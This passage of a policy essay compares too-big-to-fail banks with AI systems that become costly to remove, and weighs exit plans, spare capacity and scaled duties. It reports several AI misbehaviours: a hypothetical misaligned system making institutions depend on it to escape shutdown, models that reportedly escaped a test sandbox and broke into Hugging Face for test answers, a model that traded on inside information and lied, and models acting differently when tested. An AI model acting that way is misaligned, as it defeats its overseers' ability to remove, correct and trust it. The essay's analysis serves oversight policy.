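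Neither resolution would bind the government. Manríquez (2026), in *'Let Them Fail'*, explains that Casar's would change no law and will lapse in January unless he reintroduces it in the new, Democratic-controlled Congress. Officials could also use some of the main rescue tools without asking Congress. The Federal Reserve needs only the Treasury secretary's approval for emergency lending, and the Treasury can, with the president's consent, use its Exchange Stabilization Fund, which guaranteed money market funds in 2008. The Dodd-Frank limits on the Fed's emergency lending would still allow a programme open to many firms, and such a programme could help AI companies' lenders.

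These promises face the same commitment problem as the ones about banks, because they don't make a collapse any less damaging.

Schiff's other proposal, to reduce risk and debt before a crisis, would do more. He wants regulators to act early on regional banks and pension funds as well as the largest banks. The Open Markets Institute, a research group that campaigns against monopolies, also wants early preparation. *Brace for Impact*, its joint report with Americans for Financial Reform, sets out weaknesses that could turn an AI crash into a financial crisis and steps to limit the damage. In another of the institute's reports, *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a rescue. Officials will find it much easier to refuse a rescue if they have already limited the harm a failure would do.

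### Are lenders already counting on a rescue?

Schiff suggests that investors may be expecting a bailout like the one in 2008, but he gives no evidence that they are. 樊 reports that spreads on investment-grade corporate bonds had changed little and were below their long-run median, but this doesn't show whether lenders expect a bailout. They would accept such low spreads if they saw little danger, or if they saw danger but expected the government to pay.

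The price of credit default swaps on Nvidia, which pay out if it defaults, reached a record in 2026 after a wave of AI deals worth $750 billion, according to The Next Web. Lenders evidently didn't regard Nvidia's debt as fully guaranteed, but they could still have expected some help. Suppose a chipmaker's chance of failing within a year rises from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, and its lenders would lose 60 percent of what they are owed if it failed without a rescue. If lenders expect no rescue, the swap price should rise from 12 to 36 basis points. If they think a rescue is 50 percent likely, it should rise from 6 to 18. The price triples in both cases, so a record high doesn't show whether lenders expect a rescue.

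As with banks, the evidence for an implicit guarantee would be stronger if credit default swaps on an AI company stayed cheap while its share price implied a high risk of failure, or if credit spreads responded less to risk at the largest AI borrowers than at smaller ones.

Bond prices around the "backstop" episode could provide another test. If lenders to companies that depended on OpenAI's spending had hoped for a federal guarantee, those companies' bonds should have lost value relative to other technology bonds when Sacks ruled out a bailout. But Friar had withdrawn her remark the night before, so some of the fall might have come before Sacks's statement. A guarantee for new data centres would also have brought these companies more business, so their bonds could have fallen when it was ruled out even if nobody had expected the government to cover their existing debts.

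## What carries over to an AI system that is costly to remove?

Two parts of the banking case carry over fairly well to AI. Removing a system that many people rely on can hurt people who had no say in adopting it, which makes a promise to remove it hard to believe. There is less evidence that anyone behaves worse because they expect an AI system to stay in use. Nobody appears to have documented an AI system making people depend on it in order to avoid removal.

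A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could make hospitals, firms and government offices depend on it so heavily that the people able to switch it off would choose not to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise describes how people may be technically able to stop a system but keep it running because they depend on it.

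The more firms depend on an AI system, the more evidence officials need before removing it. Suppose a misaligned system would do $100 billion of damage if it stayed in use, and removing it would cost $2 billion. Officials who want to minimize the expected cost should remove it once they think the chance that it is misaligned is above 2 percent. If more firms come to rely on it and removal would cost $30 billion, the same officials should wait until the chance is above 30 percent. A suspicion strong enough to justify removal in the first year may therefore be too weak by the fifth, even if nobody has become careless.

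An AI system might make people depend on it, for example by advising a hospital to drop its backup software. But people may also come to depend on a system simply because it is useful, and that dependence would protect a misaligned system from removal just as well.

### Who makes the comparison?

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, draw directly on bank regulation. They worry that a few similar models are taking over decisions that many separate people used to make, so that mistakes no longer cancel out. In late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for an estimated 88 percent of the language-model services that businesses built into their own software. Chin and colleagues suggest obligations that grow with an AI company's systemic importance, as a G-SIB's obligations do. They point out that regulators keep the top G-SIB bucket empty to deter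 banks from growing into it. They do not work out how to measure an AI company's importance.

In *AI and financial stability*, a set of slides for a banking supervision conference, the economist Jon Danielsson (2025) argues that AI earns trust by doing simple tasks well, then gets harder ones, and becomes essential whatever senior managers want. He does not propose bank-style rules for this. If AI saves a firm a lot of money, he finds it "usually not credible" for the firm to say that it would never use AI for some purpose or would always keep a human involved. He also doubts that a kill switch would help much. An exchange can suspend trading, but if other systems need an AI to function, shutting it down might cause more disruption than leaving it on.

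*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to the whole of society. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms and governments to hand more and more work and decisions to AI, because those that refuse will lose out. People would slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even without any AI trying to take it. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become permanent and even end in human extinction.

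That outcome requires many more steps than the worry about a single system. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while human influence declines. If dependence caused serious and visible failures along the way, people might slow down or change course. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that handing over tasks is not a loss of control if people can still replace the system and take the decisions back.

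### Harm to people who did not choose the system

Lehman's bankruptcy probably made the 2008 crisis considerably worse for people who had never dealt with the firm. No removal of an AI system has caused comparable harm, but the American military's break with one AI supplier gives some idea of what removal involves.

In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic had refused to lift limits on military use, saying that the models could then be used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to 아이뉴스24's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등* (2026), a Korean news article that cites the BBC. The Pentagon had used Claude for research and intelligence analysis, including inside Palantir's data platform, the Maven Smart System.

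In June, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model because of a dispute between their department and the company (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). At the time, the United States and its closest intelligence partners were warning that advanced AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and the defence against them. The loss of access is a long way from the harm a large bank failure can do, and it is weak evidence of what would happen if a model disappeared everywhere.

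Removing an AI model could spread harm through a shortage of replacements, rather than through unpaid debts as a bank failure does. Suppose three providers serve 40, 35 and 25 percent of the market, and each has 10 percent more computing capacity than it currently uses. A single customer of the largest provider can easily switch to another. But if the largest provider's model is removed, the other two can take on customers making up only 6 percent of the market, which leaves 34 percent without a replacement until someone installs more chips. Each customer's exit plan could therefore look sound on its own and still fail when everyone used theirs at once.

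### Could anyone commit to removing it?

Governments have repeatedly set out to impose losses on a bank's lenders and then backed down, as the American authorities did with Silicon Valley Bank's depositors. A promise to remove an AI system would face the same commitment problem if, when the time came, removal looked more expensive than keeping the system.

The Pentagon case is evidence that governments can sometimes carry out such a removal. The department had planned to stop using Anthropic's products by the end of August, but 아이뉴스24 reports that it was late because Claude was embedded in several systems. On September 11, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration that was nearly complete. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in late September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s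 blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), and the BBC reported in early October that the department had stopped using the products.

Dependence therefore seems to have delayed this removal by weeks rather than years. The department also had replacements ready. At the end of August it added Grok and ChatGPT to an internal AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

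This counts against the strongest version of the worry, that an embedded system is practically impossible to remove. But the Pentagon was a single customer with a very large budget, and rival companies were eager for its business. Other customers could keep using Claude. The department was also acting on a dispute about terms of use, and it didn't have to decide whether ambiguous evidence of misalignment justified the disruption. Withdrawing a model from all its customers on such evidence would be a much harder test of commitment, and nobody has had to do it.

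### Do people behave differently when they expect a system to stay?

Expected protection changed behaviour in banking. Lenders charged the largest banks less for risk, and banks that were approved for government capital in 2008 and 2009 then made riskier loans, even when they never took the money. In AI, the closest counterparts to a bank's lenders are a system's customers. Customers who expect a system to stay may stop maintaining an alternative, much as lenders who expect a rescue stop watching the bank.

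Suppose a backup costs a firm $1 million a year, and losing its AI system without one would cost it $20 million. If the firm thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that the system will be withdrawn, its expected annual loss without a backup is $2 million, so it keeps the backup. At 2 percent, the expected loss is only $400,000, so it drops the backup. If 1,000 firms do the same, they add $20 billion to the cost of removing the system. Officials are then less willing to remove it, which makes the firms' low estimate correct. Farhi and Tirole's collective moral hazard works the same way.

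Some firms have given up their alternatives. Chin and colleagues describe Klarna, a payments company, which reported that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in the first month and did the work of 700 human agents. Klarna then let its workforce shrink. Service got worse, especially on unusual problems, and the company had to start hiring again.

Klarna cut staff to save money, and there is no sign that it expected anyone to protect the assistant. It was also able to reverse course because customers noticed the poor service. Even so, the case shows how quickly a firm can lose the staff it would need to operate without AI.

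Kulveit and colleagues think this can begin before AI can do the work. If firms and students expect AI to take over a job, they invest less in learning it, which leaves fewer people to fall back on. There is also some evidence that using AI makes people worse at working without it. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials by Liu and others in which people solved problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They then got 57 percent of fraction problems right, compared with 73 percent for people who had never had the assistant. The trials measured performance just after people lost the assistant, so they don't show a lasting loss of skill.

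There is no comparable evidence about developers. A company that expected its model to stay in use whatever happened might spend less on finding faults in it, just as a protected bank can take more risk. Or it might spend more, because a failure would affect more customers and damage a more valuable business. Protection could change the AI system's own behaviour only if the system took the prospect of removal into account when choosing what to do.

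### Does an AI system steer towards protection?

The evidence that banks grew in order to become too big to fail is weak, resting mostly on eight mergers. The evidence that AI systems would try to become costly to remove is weaker still, because it consists only of a theoretical argument. A system that can plan might find that staying in operation helps it with almost any task, even if nobody trained it to value its own survival. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that this could happen but stress that it depends on the system and its limits. They don't think every capable AI must seek power or resist being stopped.

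An incident in July 2026 makes part of the argument more plausible. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safety filters turned off. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of teaching slides (Danielsson, 2026), reports that the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test.

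The models were pursuing a narrow goal in a harmful way that nobody had intended. They were not trying to stay in use or to make anyone rely on them, and a single break-in is very different from building dependence over several years. More relevant evidence would be a system giving worse advice when users asked how to replace it, or repeatedly recommending the removal of backups. Even these behaviors could have innocent causes. For example, a system trained to save its customers money might recommend dropping a backup for that reason.

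A developer also has a commercial reason to make its product hard to leave, regardless of what the model does. For now, unplanned dependence is therefore a much better explanation of why an AI system is hard to remove than any strategy by the system. Banking consolidated in a similar way, mostly for reasons that had little to do with rescues.

### Where the comparison fails

When an insolvent bank runs out of cash on a Friday, officials have to decide what to do with it by Monday. A misaligned AI system may seem to work well for years, so those in charge can keep putting off the decision. Suppose removing the system would cost $10 billion, and each year of keeping it would do $3 billion of expected harm. An official who looks only one year ahead keeps it. If each later official does the same, the expected harm reaches $15 billion after five years, which is more than removal would have cost.

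Harm may also be hard to see. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a credit-scoring model at a lender that gradually takes on a new kind of customer. The model still scores every application on time and the monitoring system reports no fault, but the model's decisions get steadily worse. A misaligned system that concealed its actions would be harder to catch than this model, which has only drifted.

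Danielsson adds two reasons to expect problems with AI in finance to be detected late. People learn to trust an AI in normal times, but it is least reliable in a crisis, because crises are rare and there is little data on them to train it. Supervisors also tend to use the same few models as the firms they supervise, so they can miss the same problems. When every institution reports the same results, supervisors may take the agreement as confirmation.

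A bank's protection affects prices such as its bond spreads, but an AI system's protection has no comparable price, because no market trades on the chance that someone will switch off a particular model. The developer's bond and share prices reflect the company's prospects rather than the model's, since a bankrupt company's model can keep running under a new owner.

Users could measure dependence more directly by switching the system off for a day and recording how much of their work still got done. This would measure the disruption that leads people to protect the system, but not whether anyone expected that protection. Governments could not close a bank for a day to run the same test.

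In most cases, an AI system is probably also easier to remove than a bank, because engineers can restore an earlier version or connect a rival's model, and customers don't have to recover any loans first. But restoring an old version doesn't bring back staff who have left, and the old version may have had the same unwanted goal. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that define it, users can also keep running their own copies after the developer withdraws it.

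A rival's model may also share the fault. Danielsson notes that models with downloadable weights are trained on much the same data as the leading commercial ones, so switching to one does not fully avoid concentration. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that if many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks instead of only giving answers) run on the same underlying model, adding more agents does not spread the risk of a fault in that model.

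The biggest difference between the two cases is motive. Bank managers want pay, prestige and to keep their jobs, and regulators can take these away. Danielsson argues that an AI does not care about prison or a lost bonus, so nobody knows how to give it good incentives. He cites an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which a model told to maximise profits and obey securities law traded on inside information, then lied about it. Penalties can still affect the developer, which may retrain or restrict the model, but that works only if the developer can find the problem.

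Researchers can test a model in ways they could never test a bank manager. They could ask a thousand copies for advice on backup systems, tell half of them that the customer was thinking of replacing the model, and compare the answers. Economists studying bank mergers had only eight deals to examine and no control over any of them. However, a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it, a weakness Nagaraj and Lee point out in AI evaluations generally.

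### AI versions of the bank reforms

The bank reforms try to make it possible to close a firm without stopping its services. The same aim makes sense for AI, and four of the reforms have fairly natural counterparts. Only the idea of scaled duties comes directly from Chin and colleagues' comparison with banks.

| Bank reform | AI counterpart | What it would not solve |
|---|---|---|
| Living will | An exit plan that users rehearse with the system off | Many customers leaving at once |
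| Loss-absorbing debt | Spare staff, or reserved capacity on another model | Harm the system has already done |
| Capital surcharge | Duties that grow with how much people rely on the system | Disagreement about how to measure reliance |
| Single point of entry | Replacing the model while the service keeps running | A replacement with the same fault |

Exit plans are the easiest to introduce, because a firm can start on its own. Shelby sorts a firm's AI systems by what would happen if they stopped working. A system is substitutable if another model could take over, degradable if the firm could manage with a slower manual process or a simple set of rules, and irreducible if the service would stop too. A bank that replaces its old rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model, and then deletes the rules, may have made that system irreducible without noticing.

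Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if it exists on paper but the firm no longer has the staff or skills to use it. Suppose an assistant does the work of 700 people and the firm's plan is to return to human agents, but it has kept only 150. Those agents could handle about a fifth of the work on the first day without the assistant, and less if they were out of practice. A rehearsal would reveal the shortfall in an afternoon, just as preparing a living will can reveal a bank's hidden dependencies.

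Loss-absorbing debt is harder to copy. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve, argue that AI agents have no equivalent of bank capital. A bank's losses are financial, so capital can cover them. An AI agent might leak medical records, send a payment that nobody can recall, or break a law, and these harms can't be added up in a common unit. The protections against them aren't interchangeable either, because staff who review an agent's actions can't replace the ability to undo them. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works for irreversible harm, since no reserve can make leaked records private again.

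Their argument is convincing for the harm an AI system does, but it leaves room for a reserve of spare staff and computing capacity, which would reduce the disruption of removing a system and so make it easier to decide on removal. In the example with three providers, the smaller two would need spare capacity equal to 40 percent of the market, and they had 6 percent. That capacity would be expensive, but a regulator could make the largest provider pay for it, much as G-SIBs have to issue bonds that protect others if they fail. The reserve would have to be committed in advance, since a backup that several customers are counting on is no use if they need it at the same time.

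Duties that scale with reliance on a system require a way to measure that reliance, and European law offers two imperfect measures. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines, puts extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) objects that a threshold based on training calculations can miss a smaller system deep inside critical infrastructure, while catching a huge model that few institutions rely on.

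Counting users is better but still incomplete, because a model that checks payments at twenty banks may have only a few hundred direct users. The G-SIB score has a category for services that would be hard to replace, and an AI score would need to weight that category heavily.

The duties themselves could follow the reasoning behind the Federal Reserve's surcharge, which aims to make failure less likely at banks whose failure would do more harm. Nagaraj and Lee estimate an agent's expected harm by multiplying the chance of a harmful action, its severity and how far the damage can reach. If each action has a chance *h* of being harmful and the agent takes *T* actions before anyone reviews its work, the chance of at least one harmful action is

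1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

With *h* at 0.1 percent, this comes to 9.5 percent for 100 actions and 4.9 percent for 50. A regulator could therefore roughly offset a doubling of an agent's reach by requiring people to review its work twice as often. This wouldn't help with an irreversible harmful action, because the review would come too late.

An official list of important AI systems could also backfire. Customers might drop their backups if they took a listing as a sign that the government would keep the system running. Bank regulators faced the same problem when they began naming systemically important banks.

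The AI counterpart of single point of entry is to replace the model while keeping the service running. Shelby recommends that firms put a common interface between their software and the model, so they can connect another provider's model without rebuilding everything. The Pentagon's portal, which offers several companies' models in one place, is probably a modest version of this.

The change would rarely be seamless. Suppose a system handles a million cases a month and gets 95 percent right, while its replacement gets 92 percent right. Errors rise from 50,000 to 80,000 a month, and someone has to find and correct the extra 30,000. To replace the model, a firm therefore needs spare staff as well as an interface. Chin and colleagues suggest giving an AI system more responsibility in small, reversible steps, and reversing a step as soon as the system does worse than what it replaced. A firm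 that had done this would already know how to operate while relying less on the system.

### What existing rules require

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and other financial firms to have exit strategies for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. It also requires these firms to test their systems and report serious incidents, and it puts the most important suppliers under direct oversight. Shelby notes that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as technology under DORA, so these duties cover it.

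British financial firms must identify their important services, decide how much disruption to each would be tolerable, and show that they can stay within that limit in a severe but plausible crisis. Separately, a 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure would threaten financial stability. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that designation brings a supplier partly within financial regulation, mainly through governance duties like those of the firms it serves. In July 2026, Shelby reported that commentators expected major AI and cloud companies to be among those designated.

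These rules come closer to living wills than anything in the EU's AI Act, which is mainly about whether a system is safe, fair and properly documented. Shelby's central point is that a system can meet all those requirements and still be impossible to replace. But DORA and the British regimes apply only to finance, so they don't require an exit plan from a hospital or tax office that relies on the same model as a bank.

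They also deal mainly with interruption. A model that stays up and gives bad answers will never exceed a limit on hours of downtime, and neither will one that does its job well while pursuing another goal. Shelby would have firms limit errors too, by deciding in advance how wrong a model can be before they treat it as having failed. That would catch a credit model that had drifted, but it would do little about a misaligned system that performed well on every measure its users had chosen.

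Banks that plan separately also can't see how many others have chosen the same backup. Supervisors could find out by collecting the plans and testing them together. The British Parliament's Treasury Committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. Supervisors could use one such test to check whether the remaining providers would have enough capacity if every bank lost the most widely used model on the same morning.
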